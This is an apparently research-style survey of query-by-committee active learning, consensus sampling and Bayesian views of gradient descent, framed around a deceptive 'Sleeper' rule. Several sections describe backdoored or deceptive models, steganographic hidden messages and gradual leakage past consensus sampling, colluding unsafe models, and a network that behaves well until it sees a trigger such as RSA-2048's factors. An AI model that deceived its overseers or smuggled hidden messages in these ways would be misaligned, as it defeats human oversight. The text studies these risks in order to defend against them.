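The theorem assumes that committee members are drawn exactly from the posterior, the hypothesis class contains the true rule (realizability), labels are always correct, and inputs come from one fixed distribution. The first assumption also requires the prior to be correct, because the committee members and the true rule must come from the same distribution.

Freund and colleagues partly relaxed the condition on the prior. If no set of rules is more than λ times as likely in reality as under the learner's prior, the limit on inputs rises by a factor of about λ², but the limit on labels rises only with log λ. For a single fixed rule with prior weight p, λ is 1/p. Learning a rule with a prior weight of one in a million could require a trillion times as many inputs but relatively few extra labels. The logarithm resembles the log(1/w) in the mixture bound, but it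 appears in a limit on labels instead of loss.

Wrong labels do more damage. Suppose the clerk's true limit is 0.65, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.70, and the clerk holds a payment of 0.50 by mistake. The learner removes every rule with a limit above 0.50, including the true one. All later queries concern payments below 0.50, which the clerk correctly releases, so the interval shrinks towards 0.50. The members soon agree on almost every payment, but they wrongly hold those between 0.50 and 0.65, which make up 15 percent of the total. Disagreement no longer measures error, and the stopping rule cannot detect this.

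Dasgupta and Tosh (2018), in *Structural query-by-committee*, replaced elimination with a penalty. When a rule's prediction differs from the answer, the learner multiplies the rule's weight by e^(−β). The correct answer need only be the most likely one, by a margin λ (not the λ above), and β must be at most λ/2. In their example, a person gives the correct answer 10 percent of the time and each of ten wrong answers 9 percent of the time, so the margin is 0.01 and β is at most 0.005. With β at 0.005, a rule loses half a percent of its weight per contradiction, and it must be contradicted 921 more times than the true rule for its weight to fall a hundredfold relative to the true rule's.

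They proved that the posterior weight of the true rule converges to one. The true rule no longer has to be a random draw from the prior, but it must have positive prior weight in a finite class, and the committee members must still be draws from the posterior. The method also lets a person correct part of a larger answer, such as a grouping of ten items. In a test on handwritten digits, it needed 1,250 labels to match the error that random sampling reached with 2,500.

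This method draws its questions from a fixed pool, and each question must have some chance of being chosen. If the pool includes the large transfer, the learner can ask about it before it happens, and Sleeper eventually loses its weight. If the pool doesn't include the transfer, the learner cannot use the answers to tell Careful from Sleeper.

Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby write in *Query By Committee Made Real* that nobody had implemented the original algorithm as written, because it requires exact posterior draws and all known sampling methods were unreasonably slow. They found a shortcut for linear classifiers with a uniform prior. Whether two such classifiers disagree on a new input depends only on their components along that input and the inputs already queried. After k queries, the learner can therefore sample in at most k + 1 dimensions without changing the probability of a query.

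A random walk samples the smaller space by repeatedly picking a direction and then a random point along it. The theory requires a very large number of steps, but a few hundred to a few thousand worked in practice. On a simulated problem with 15 dimensions and 120 labels, the committee's error was about 0.7 percent, compared with 6 percent for a support vector machine (a standard linear method) trained on random examples. In a second test, which classified photographs of faces as male or female using 5,100 pixels per image, the committee's error with 140 labels was on average 3.6 percentage points lower than the support vector machine's. Its last queries included overexposed faces and faces half hidden by scarves, which are unusual inputs. The method still assumes a perfect rule, correct labels and a fixed distribution, and its shortcut does not apply to the weights of a deep network.

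### Querying on any disagreement

A learner can also choose queries without sampling a committee. In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) queried an input whenever any two rules in the version space disagreed on it, which is the unanimity rule from the previous section applied to random inputs. Skipping the other inputs loses no information, because their labels would not remove any rule, as *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) points out. In the threshold example, the learner queries every payment inside the interval, so it queries a random payment with probability w instead of w/3. Each label provides 0.72 bits on average instead of 0.84.

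The number of labels depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks. Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this in 2007, called the disagreement coefficient. Define the distance between two rules as the share of inputs on which they differ. For each distance r, take all the rules within r of the truth and find the probability P(r) that at least one of them differs from the truth on a random input. The coefficient is

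θ = the largest value of P(r)/r over all r > 0

For thresholds, θ is 2, because rules within r of the true limit can differ from it only on amounts up to r above or below it. A small coefficient means nearly correct rules disagree only in a small region. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz explain in *Active Learning* (2010) that active learning can improve exponentially on random labelling if θ is constant. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) gives the same result for Cohn and colleagues' method. For N rules, the number of labels grows roughly as θ · log N · log(1/ε). *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) applies the coefficient to a version of the method for neural networks.

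Deceptive hypotheses make the coefficient θ large. Suppose the hypotheses are Careful, which is correct, and 1,000 Sleepers, each of which deviates on a different payment that occurs once in a million. Each Sleeper is wrong on only one millionth of the inputs, but together they create disagreement on 1,000 millionths, so θ is 1,000. The formula's limit on the number of labels is then larger than the number of rules, so it does not improve on the worst case of N − 1 queries. *Activized Learning* (2011) notes that for many problems, active learning in the worst case needs as many labels as passive learning.

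The region of disagreement is also hard to compute. Cohn and colleagues considered approximations that are too large, which waste some labels but overlook nothing, and approximations that are too small, which can leave out disputed inputs. They showed the danger of a region that is too small with a single network that queried only where its output was between 0.1 and 0.9. The target had two separate parts, and the initial random sample missed one of them. After ten rounds, the network's queries had concentrated on the sampled part and left out the other. Two rules drawn from the posterior also give a region that is too small, since they can agree on an input where other rules disagree. Drawing a new pair for each input makes up for this over time.

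*Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) does not assume that any rule is perfect or that the labels are correct. Its algorithm, A², samples labels from the region of disagreement and calculates upper and lower limits on every rule's error there. It removes a rule only when that rule's lower limit is above another rule's upper limit. If one rule's limits are 2 and 6 percent, A² removes a rule with limits of 8 and 12 percent but keeps one with limits of 5 and 9 percent.

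For thresholds, A² provably needs far fewer labels than random labelling when the noise is small compared with the permitted error. With more noise, this advantage disappears. If the best rule's error rate is η and the learner may exceed it by ε, any active learner needs on the order of η²/ε² labels, which is about 2,500 for η = 5 percent and ε = 0.1 percent. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) shows that A² never learns at a significantly worse rate than random labelling, and that θ also determines its worst-case rate. However, A² has the same safety weakness as regret, because it compares error rates and so may prefer Sleeper.

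| Method | Committee | Perfect rule needed? | Correct labels needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freund and colleagues | Two exact posterior draws | Yes | Yes |
| Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues | Random-walk draws of linear classifiers | Yes | Yes |
| Dasgupta and Tosh | Posterior draws from a finite class | Yes | No, if the correct answer is the most likely |
| Cohn and colleagues | Whole version space | Yes | Yes |
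| Balcan and colleagues | All rules not yet ruled out | No | No |

All five analyses assume a fixed source of inputs or questions, but the assumption serves different purposes. If a learner tracks the whole version space and keeps querying on any disagreement, its predictions are correct whenever it doesn't query, even on unfamiliar inputs, provided that realizability holds and the labels are correct. Its analysis needs the fixed distribution only to bound how often it queries. In query by committee, the error bound itself depends on the distribution, so the theorem gives no guarantee once the input distribution changes.

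### What a sample leaves out

Even if the inputs don't change, an average error below 1 percent offers little protection against Sleeper. If the large transfer occurs once in a million payments, Sleeper's error rate is one in a million. The learner would almost certainly have stopped after its 808 uneventful payments without seeing the transfer.

Suppose the learner never stops, and the transfer arrives when Careful has posterior weight p. Every other hypothesis would release the money. The chance that M independent posterior draws all miss Careful is

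(1 − p)^M

| Careful's posterior weight | Chance that five members all miss it | Members needed to include it with 95 percent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 2,995 |

For small p, the number of members needed is about 3/p. The number of queries in Christiano's hard case also grew in proportion to 1/p.

A committee of two queries the transfer with probability 2p(1 − p), or about 2 percent when p is 0.01. This would be enough for a common type of payment, because the learner draws a new pair each time. It would query after about 50 such payments on average, and the answer would correct the posterior. With a single large transfer, it gets only one chance. A committee that never changes, such as a deep ensemble after training, gets no new draws even for common payments, so if it lacks a careful member, it lacks one on every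 input.

The help-seeking imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda avoids this problem because it doesn't sample. With α at 0.01, it keeps every hypothesis whose posterior weight is at least 0.01, so it always includes Careful. It keeps at most 1/α hypotheses, or 100 in this case. A sample of 300 is three times as large and still misses Careful 5 percent of the time. If Sleeper has the other 99 percent of the posterior, about 297 of the 300 draws will be copies of Sleeper.

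Listing hypotheses requires a way to find each one and calculate its weight, which nobody has for large neural networks. Sampling needs only the draws, although practical samplers introduce their own errors, which a later section examines. Cohn and colleagues tried a middle option, choosing members that fit the data but differ from each other as much as possible. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan point out that such members are hard to find. The approach also does not carry over directly to models that predict probabilities, because the data completely rule out almost none of those models.

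## Can a committee of generative models inherit the safety of its safest members?

The clerk's committees so far depended on a posterior that gave Careful enough weight. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that needs no posterior. It works with any k generative models that assign a probability to every possible output for a prompt and can draw an output at random. The designer assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The method either returns an output or abstains, and its risk is at most a fixed multiple of the average risk of the safest s models.

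The method targets harms that nobody can find by looking at the output. A program may contain a planted vulnerability, and an ordinary picture of a cat may carry a secret message (steganography). Some of these harms are provably undetectable by inspection, even for a superhuman inspector, but the models' probabilities can still reveal them. If one model is far more likely than the others to produce a particular picture, that is a reason to distrust the picture even though it looks normal.

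### The sampling rule

For a given prompt, let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i assigns to output y. The algorithm runs for at most R rounds, and the designer chooses R.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under all k models.
3. Return y with probability a(y), the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k.
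4. Otherwise discard y and start the next round. After R failed rounds, abstain.

The average of the s lowest probabilities cannot exceed the average of all k, so a(y) is at most 1. The algorithm accepts any output to which all the models assign the same probability. If there are three models and s = 2, it rejects any output that only one of them could have produced.

Suppose two Carefuls and one Sleeper face the large transfer, with s = 2. They assign "release" probabilities of 0, 0 and 1. The average of the two lowest is 0, so the algorithm never releases the money. They assign "hold" probabilities of 1, 1 and 0. The average of the two lowest is 1/2 and the average of all three is 2/3, so when the algorithm draws "hold", it accepts it with probability 3/4. Within ten rounds, it has a 99.9 percent chance of holding the transfer, and otherwise it abstains.

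With two Sleepers and one Careful, the same settings release the transfer just as reliably. Setting s to 1 prevents this because the rule then uses only the lowest probability, as the help-seeking imitator does. Both choices score zero, so the algorithm always abstains.

The rule also rejects good answers that only one model could find. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because that model could be the malicious one. Their example is a random number generator that looked like the best design available and had the approval of NIST, the US standards agency. Years later, it turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

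### Why the risk is bounded

In any round, the chance of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by a(y) cancels that average, so the chance that the round returns y is

m(y) = average of the s lowest values among p₁(y), …, pₖ(y)

There are at most R rounds, so the algorithm returns y with a total probability of at most R · m(y). Now take any set U of unsafe outputs and any group S of s models. For each output, the s lowest probabilities average no more than the s probabilities from S. Summing over U gives

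P(output is in U) ≤ R · Σ m(y) over y in U ≤ R · (average of pᵢ(U) over the models in S)

This holds for every group of s models, including the safest group, which proves the bound. Nobody has to define U or recognise its members. The other k − s models can be arbitrary, and the proof doesn't require the models to fail independently.

Suppose two of three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe output, and the third has a chance of one half. With s = 2 and R = 10, the bound is 10 times one in a million, or one in 100,000. A plain mixture, which picks a model at random and returns its output, has a risk of about 17 percent.

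The factor R makes the bound of little use when the safe models are only fairly safe. In a November 2025 talk on the method, Adam Kalai guessed that a user can trick current models into harmful answers about 5 percent of the time, and multiplying that by ten gives a bound of 50 percent. The method is better suited to guarding against hidden messages and planted vulnerabilities, because a safe model should be extremely unlikely to produce any particular one.

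### How often it abstains

Let Z be the sum of m(y) over all outputs, which is the chance that a single round returns something. The rounds are independent, so the algorithm abstains with probability

(1 − Z)^R

Z depends on how much the safe models' predictions overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no output in common. With three models and s = 2, the second-lowest probability of an output is at least the lower of the two safe models' probabilities, whatever probability the third model assigns. Z is therefore at least half the overlap. If the safe models overlap by 0.2, the algorithm abstains at most 35 percent of the time with ten rounds. Running 44 rounds lowers that limit to 1 percent but raises the risk bound from 10 in a million to 44 in a million.

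The abstention rate can be bounded only if a majority of the models are safe. Otherwise, the unsafe models can block every answer by giving zero probability to everything the safe models would produce. The risk bound holds even without a safe majority. Kalai and colleagues also proved that the trade-off between abstention and risk is optimal. Any rule that abstains less often must have a higher worst-case ratio between the probability it gives an output and the average probability that a group of s models gives the same output.

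They introduce the idea with a simpler rule, the pointwise median, which returns each output with probability proportional to the median of the k models' probabilities for it. If most models are safe, this median lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models assign, so the risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap. For two safe models with one-in-a-million risks and an overlap of 0.2, the bound is again one in 100,000, and the rule never abstains. However, there is no known efficient way to sample from the median, and a user who can't tell which models are safe can't measure their overlap.

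The ability to abstain matters most when the overlap is tiny. Suppose two safe models each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a particular harmful answer, a third model gives it half the time, and the three have no other answers in common. Z is then one in a million. With R = 10, every answer that consensus sampling returns is the harmful one, but it stays within its bound because it abstains 99.999 percent of the time.

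### Making the assumption true

The method comes from work on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) wanted a model that would not reproduce protected works from its training data. They split the data into two parts, with each work in only one part, and train a model on each. One of the two models was therefore not trained on any given work and would reproduce it only by chance. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the total is one. If each model reproduces a different memorised text half the time and the two otherwise behave identically, the combined model never reproduces either text.

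The split guarantees a safe member for every work, so the designer doesn't have to assume one exists. If a work may appear in up to m training examples, m + 1 parts are enough. The hard step is finding all the near-copies of a work, since a missed copy in the other part would make both models unsafe for that work.

The same construction can limit damage from poisoned data, which an attacker adds to training sets to change a model's behaviour. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) builds on a defence that trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data and takes a vote. Each altered example can affect only one model, so an output that leads the runner-up by at least 2c + 1 votes still wins after any c alterations. For consensus sampling, a limit on the number of poisoned examples would likewise limit the number of poisoned members, but the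 other members could still share an unrelated fault that makes them unsafe.

Vyas and colleagues' main rule rescales the probabilities and never abstains, which can undo the protection. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) constructs a case like the harmful-answer example above, but without the abstentions. A user describes the ideas of a protected work without quoting it. One model has memorised the work and always returns it, while the other gives it only a tiny probability. The lower of the two probabilities is zero for every other output, so after rescaling the combined model returns the work every time.

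### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested consensus sampling on random 64-bit strings. One safe source was uniform, and the other made each bit a one with probability 0.52. The unsafe source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits at positions fixed by a key. They ran 20,000 trials for each setting, varying the number of rounds, R, from 1 to 5. Consensus sampling did little to suppress a one-bit secret, which appears in half of all random strings anyway. It suppressed longer secrets much more strongly, and abstained less as R rose. For a 16-bit secret, the formulas give abstention rates of about 56 percent with one round and 6 percent with five. With five rounds, they give a risk of at most roughly one in 13,000.

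The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open image-generation model. Two sources generated ordinary images for prompts such as "a horse running through a meadow". A third used a published steganographic scheme to hide a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each image, and the decoder recovered the number from all 150 of its images. A plain mixture would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling, with s = 2, returned none across 30 prompts.

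| Rounds | Abstention observed | Abstention predicted by (1 − Z)^R | Images with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | 23% | 25% | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 0% | 6% | 0 of 30 |

The predicted column uses Z = 1/2 because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. The third source was easy to reject because it put all its probability on its own image. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It confirms that the algorithm works on real image probabilities, but it doesn't test whether separately trained models overlap enough.

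### Long answers

The main practical obstacle is that the models' predictions need to overlap enough. Vyas and colleagues trained two language models of 350 million parameters on separate parts of a web-text dataset and applied the lower-probability rule to each token (a word or piece of a word). The combined model predicted text slightly better than either model alone, with a loss of 3.16 instead of 3.20. The average penalty for disagreement was 0.228 bits per token, which corresponds to an overlap of about 85 percent.

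That is high for one token, but the losses add up over a whole answer. If the loss were the same at every token, a 100-token answer would lose 23 bits, leaving an overlap of one in 7 million. The overlap between whole answers is larger than this token-by-token figure, because a model that gives one token a lower probability than another model does may give the next token a higher one. Even so, Kalai and colleagues concede that the overlap may shrink exponentially with length.

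With an overlap of one in 7 million, a committee of three could need about 10 million rounds to have an even chance of answering. For a harm that safe models cause once in a million answers, the risk bound would then be 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A safe model has a chance of about 2 to the power of −67 of accidentally producing a particular 67-bit message, the length of the hidden card number, so the bound for that harm is still about one in 15 trillion. The guarantee can therefore still be useful at low overlap if the harm is rare enough, but running 10 million rounds for one answer is impractical.

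Short, constrained answers avoid much of the problem. Two models that agree on a yes-or-no decision also overlap, and models may overlap well on chemical formulas or factual identifications. For longer text, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small model write every answer, because it is unlikely to hide messages, while the large models supply short hints or check the result. They also consider raising every acceptance probability by a factor of up to 2^L, which reduces abstention but multiplies the risk bound by 2^L.

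They are encouraged by the copyright work, where a more practical method followed. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) combines two models so that the text stays about equally likely under both as it grows. In tests on models that had memorised their training data, this method reproduced substantially less memorised text than Vyas and colleagues' rule, and its output remained coherent.

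### Repeated use

The risk bound applies to each prompt separately, so a bound of one in 100,000 allows an average of one unsafe output per 100,000 prompts. A user who resubmits a prompt after every abstention unintentionally raises R. A hundred attempts of ten rounds each amount to R = 1,000. In the harmful-answer example, a user who kept resubmitting until they got an answer would always get the harmful one.

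Information can also leak gradually. Kalai and colleagues proved that the unsafe models have no more influence over an output than if the algorithm had drawn R outputs from the safe models and let an adversary choose which one to return, or none. The adversary has R + 1 options, so each call can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 3.5 bits when R is 10. A 67-bit card number could leak over about 20 calls.

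Aloni Cohen proved a more drastic result for the copyright guarantee. A model can stay within any fixed distance of a safe model on every prompt, however small, and still let a user reconstruct its entire training data verbatim, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the length of the data. Kalai and colleagues also do not address harms that arise from several interactions together, a limitation that matters for AI agents that take many steps.

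### Answering instead of abstaining

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) object that frequent abstention makes consensus sampling impractical. Their alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling (first circulated in December 2025), always returns an output. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it shortlists the s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all of them if R is less than s. For each shortlisted output, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities assigned by the models, and it returns the output with the largest sum.

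The fallback adds a term to the risk bound:

risk ≤ R · (average risk of the s safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

where ρ is the chance that the fallback returns an unsafe output. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. That is true only once R is well above 1/Z. The factor (1 − Z)^R is simply the abstention rate of ordinary consensus sampling, and in the paper's own tests that rate averaged 76 percent.

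In the harmful-answer example, the extra term accounts for nearly all the risk. The harmful answer is the only one with an acceptance probability above zero, so it ranks first on the shortlist whenever it comes up. It also wins the final comparison if every other answer has a tiny probability, which is typical of long texts. It has an 84 percent chance of coming up at least once in ten rounds, so Reliable Consensus Sampling gives it 84 percent of the time. The plain mixture gives it 17 percent of the time, and consensus sampling 0.001 percent.

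The published results look much better. Cui and colleagues based the safe models' probabilities on three Qwen models' outputs for harmful requests, then perturbed those probabilities to simulate the unsafe models. They ran 8,000 repetitions and mainly measured the safe rate, the share of runs that ended with an answer drawn from a safe model. It averaged 77 percent, compared with 13 percent for consensus sampling. An abstention lowers the safe rate as much as an answer from an unsafe model does. The share of runs that ended with an unsafe model's answer is 100 percent minus the safe rate and the abstention rate.

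| Setting | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable version | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
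| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The reliable version gave many more answers from safe models, but it also gave more from unsafe models in every setting, about twice as many on average. These counts don't directly measure harm, because an unsafe model can give a harmless answer that the safe models would also have given. The extra answers may be worth having in a chatbot that answers ordinary questions. But in the clerk's office, where an abstention can become a query to the clerk, the fallback removes the protection that abstaining provides.

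Cui and colleagues also propose a version that learns from feedback. When someone later judges an answer unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave it the highest probability and leaves that model out on similar tasks. About 90 percent of the models it identified were unsafe. This method requires someone to discover the harm, which may never happen with a hidden message.

### "s of k are safe" and "one hypothesis is true"

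The help-seeking imitator needs one hypothesis that matches the demonstrator exactly on every input. In consensus sampling, a safe member may be wrong about almost anything as long as it rarely produces an unsafe output on the given prompt, and different members may be safe on different prompts. The bound also uses the number of safe members instead of a prior weight, and a designer can at least reason about that number for three models from three companies.

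The designer must choose s correctly. If only one of the three models in the earlier example were safe and s were still 2, the bound would be ten times the average of one in a million and one half. That is about 2.5, which is above 1 and so rules out nothing. Setting s to 1 requires only one safe member, which most closely matches "one hypothesis is true", but any single bad member can then force the ensemble to abstain.

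Consensus sampling also lacks the Bayesian learner's ability to improve. When every member is a fixed rule and s is 1, it acts only when all members agree, as the unanimity rule does. But it never removes a member that was wrong, as the unanimity rule would, so one bad member can cause abstentions indefinitely. The imitation theorem also limits harm over an endless future, while the risk that consensus sampling permits grows with every prompt.

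If too many members share a fault, consensus sampling passes it on. Three models that learned to write the same insecure code will all give the insecure program a high probability, and the algorithm will return it. Kalai and colleagues expect models from different groups, trained by different methods, to be less likely to fail together. But such models are likely to word their answers differently, which lowers their overlap and makes the committee abstain more often.

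## Can one trained network be treated as a mixture of hypotheses?

Consensus sampling needs several complete models, and training even one large model is expensive. A committee would cost far less if a single trained network already contained its members.

A single trained network does not at first appear to contain a mixture of hypotheses. Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each meant to lower the error on some training examples. Each step overwrites the previous weights, so training ends with one set of weights that computes one function. After thousands of routine payments, the Bayesian learner still gives Careful a weight of 0.4 and Sleeper 0.6. A network trained on the same payments acts like Careful, like Sleeper, or like some third rule that fits. It stores no alternative rules, no posterior weights and no record of disagreement. Weights saved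 earlier in training are a poor substitute, because they disagree with the final network mostly where they are less accurate.

### Keeping only the most probable hypothesis

In the 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must at some level do something approximately Bayesian, but doubted that Bayesian error bounds apply to it. Like Christiano, he compared training to a search for the single most probable hypothesis, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis, under a prior that favours simple ones. The help-seeking imitator needs the top several hypotheses, and Hubinger thought it would be very difficult to get them from a process that returns only one.

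For the clerk, the MAP hypothesis is Sleeper. The mixture gives "release" a probability of 0.60 on the large transfer, while a learner that keeps only the MAP hypothesis releases the money with certainty.

Cohen added that error bounds for MAP prediction scale with the inverse of the truth's prior weight, whereas those for the full mixture scale with its logarithm. Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, give both bounds. They measure error as the squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, added up over all outcomes and all time steps. If the truth is in the class and has prior weight w, the expected total is at most

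ln(1/w) for the mixture, and

1/w + ln(1/w) for MAP prediction.

For a prior weight of one in a billion, these limits are about 21 and one billion.

Their example shows that the larger limit reflects a real difference in error, not just a loose proof. It has N equally weighted hypotheses, and at each step exactly one of the remaining hypotheses will make a wrong prediction. This is the clerk's problem with N − 1 Sleepers that each deviate on a different payment. With N = 1,000, the mixture's total error is about 1.3. The MAP predictor's is about 500, because it compares the best explanation of each possible outcome and finds a tie 999 times in a row. A learner that must choose one of the tied hypotheses, and always happens to choose the one about to fail, makes 999 wrong predictions.

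Poland and Hutter describe a neural network trained with a penalty against overfitting as an approximation to a learner with one hypothesis. The number of mistakes such a learner makes is proportional to 1/w, as is the number of queries the help-seeking imitator makes in Christiano's hard case. Even the weaker bound assumes that the learner reselects its best hypothesis after every observation, which a network with frozen weights does not do.

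### Kosoy's two proposals

Kosoy rejected the sharp contrast between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, arguing that any effective learning algorithm approximates Bayesian inference in the sense that it needs few examples relative to some rich prior. If one training run finds a highly probable hypothesis, Kosoy suggested, then runs with different random starting weights, or with noise added to the training steps, might find something like the top N hypotheses. Hubinger replied that runs of the same training process probably produce highly correlated models, increasingly so as networks grow.

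Kosoy's other proposal was to train a single predictor that knows when to abstain. The designers generate many artificial worlds from a simple prior, for instance short programs or networks with random weights, and the predictor practises in all of them. Since the designers know the true probability qᵢ of each outcome in an artificial world, they can score the predicted probabilities pᵢ by

reward = 1 − (1 − δ) · max over i of (pᵢ + ε)/(qᵢ + ε)

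and give a query a reward of 0. Here δ and ε are small constants set by the designers.

If δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and the clerk in some artificial world is certain to hold the transfer, a confident "hold" earns 0.1 and a confident "release" loses 89.9. Predicting therefore beats querying only if the chance of error is below one in 900. The score also depends on whether doubt comes from randomness in the clerk's decision or from ignorance of the clerk's rule. A 50/50 prediction earns the full 0.1 if the artificial clerk really does decide by tossing a coin, but loses 44.9 if the clerk would certainly hold, so a predictor that doesn't know the rule does better by querying. Kosoy thought this exact formula was probably not quite right but that something like it might work.

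Hubinger objected that nothing guarantees a trained network will pursue the reward it was trained on. The Bayesian scheme keeps many hypotheses and gives the true one a veto, while this scheme again produces one network, which its users have to trust. Kosoy answered that performance in training can be compared with the theoretical optimum. Testing a system in n artificial worlds, each for as long as the system will be used, can reduce its probability of failure over that period to the order of 1/n. Showing a failure rate below one in a million with 95 percent confidence would take about three million such tests without a failure. Kosoy conceded that this number is prohibitive, though not exponential.

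Such trials can miss a network that deviates only under some recognisable condition. Hubinger's example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A deceptive network could behave normally until it sees the factors, and a trainer who can't factor the number can't construct that test. Kosoy replied that the training would use only artificial data. The network can't distinguish training from use if the real world is itself like a draw from the same prior, an assumption called realizability here. Hubinger thought no competitive system could be kept from learning about the real world, because almost any text from the internet reveals the date and much else.

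Kosoy also argued that a deceptive predictor must contain the knowledge it would need to abstain. If it gives a false answer on purpose, it has worked out the true one, so it represents at least two hypotheses that fit the data. A training method powerful enough to find this predictor should be able to find another that uses the same knowledge to ask for help. Hubinger countered that the weights may contain only a simple structure, such as "find a good strategy for this goal and follow it", and the network may work out the deception each time it runs. Step-by-step training might reach that structure much more easily than a structure that abstains whenever it should. Kosoy saw no reason why an abstaining predictor couldn't use the same shortcut. Neither had evidence about real networks. The argument also covers only deliberate deception, because a Sleeper that releases the transfer due to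 a gap in its training data has no true answer to draw on.

By the end, Hubinger agreed that the whole question depends on whether realizability, as Kosoy defined it, holds. He seriously doubted that it would hold in practice.

### Mixtures computed from context

One set of network weights can compute a mixture, and Kosoy's second proposal depends on this. Suppose training draws a world h with probability w(h), generates a sequence of events from it, and adjusts a network to predict each event from the earlier ones. The average −log p loss is lowest when the network's prediction equals the Bayesian mixture over worlds, with the probabilities w(h) updated on the sequence so far. The network does this updating in its calculations while its weights stay fixed. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* found that transformers and recurrent networks trained this way came close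 to known Bayes-optimal predictors.

In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues offered a similar explanation of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They argued that to predict ordinary documents well, a model has to infer the hidden subject or source of each one, and that it can apply the same inference to the examples in a prompt.

If 40 percent of the clerks in the training sequences were Careful and 60 percent were Sleepers, an ideal network would give "release" a probability of 0.60 when the transfer arrived. This single network would match the mixture exactly, but the hypotheses in the mixture are the sources that produced the training sequences. The network is still one rule for using its context, and that rule may be wrong on unusual sequences.

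Training does little to correct a rare error like this. Suppose the transfer appears in one training sequence in a million, and the network assigns "release" a probability of 0.99 where the mixture assigns 0.60. The extra loss is about 1.7 bits on that sequence, or 0.0000017 bits per sequence on average. A network can therefore closely approximate a Bayesian mixture in average loss and still be Sleeper.

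### What an output probability leaves out

Even an exact mixture outputs only the average of its hypotheses' predictions. When a network gives "release" and "hold" equal chances, it may be following one hypothesis that does the same, such as Coin, or averaging two hypotheses that make confident but contradictory predictions. Mutual information would be 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second, but calculating it requires the separate predictions. Kirsch (2024) notes in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that a single network has no well-defined mutual information.

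A second prediction can sometimes distinguish the two cases. Suppose the network reads about the transfer, then an invented answer of "hold", and then an identical second transfer. If it follows a single hypothesis that assigns 50/50 odds, the invented answer adds no information about the clerk, and its prediction stays at 50/50. If it balances two opposed hypotheses, the answer rules one out, and the network now confidently predicts "hold".

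This shows disagreement only among hypotheses that the network represents in its context and updates correctly. If training has produced Sleeper, the first prediction is already a confident "release", so there is no uncertainty to decompose.

### Is a training run a draw from the posterior?

The mixture might instead lie in the training process, with each run producing one sample from it. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which uses a random batch of examples at each step. For each setting, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, each from new random weights, and stopped training each network when it classified every training example correctly. They recorded the labels each network gave to a fixed test set, treated each distinct set of labels as one function,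 and counted how often each function came up.

They then estimated the Bayesian posterior for the same functions. This is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes a given function, provided that it fits the training data. Drawing random weights until some fit would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. (Kosoy had suggested the same tool as a way to measure a network's confidence.)

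The two sets of probabilities matched closely for several kinds of network, on images of digits and clothing and on film reviews. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found the few most probable ones. Batch size and optimiser made smaller but measurable differences.

The result supports Kosoy's restarts more than it supports the idea that one network contains a mixture. If each training run is a fair draw, a trained network is a single sample, and it may not even be the MAP hypothesis. Several runs would produce the kind of committee that query by committee assumes.

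But the experiment could not have distinguished Careful from Sleeper. Mingard and colleagues define a function by its labels on the test set, so two networks that differ only on an input outside that set count as the same function. A million runs are also too few to measure the probability of a function that turns up once in a billion. The match is therefore good evidence about common ways of labelling ordinary inputs, but not about the rare behaviour on unusual inputs that a safety guarantee depends on.

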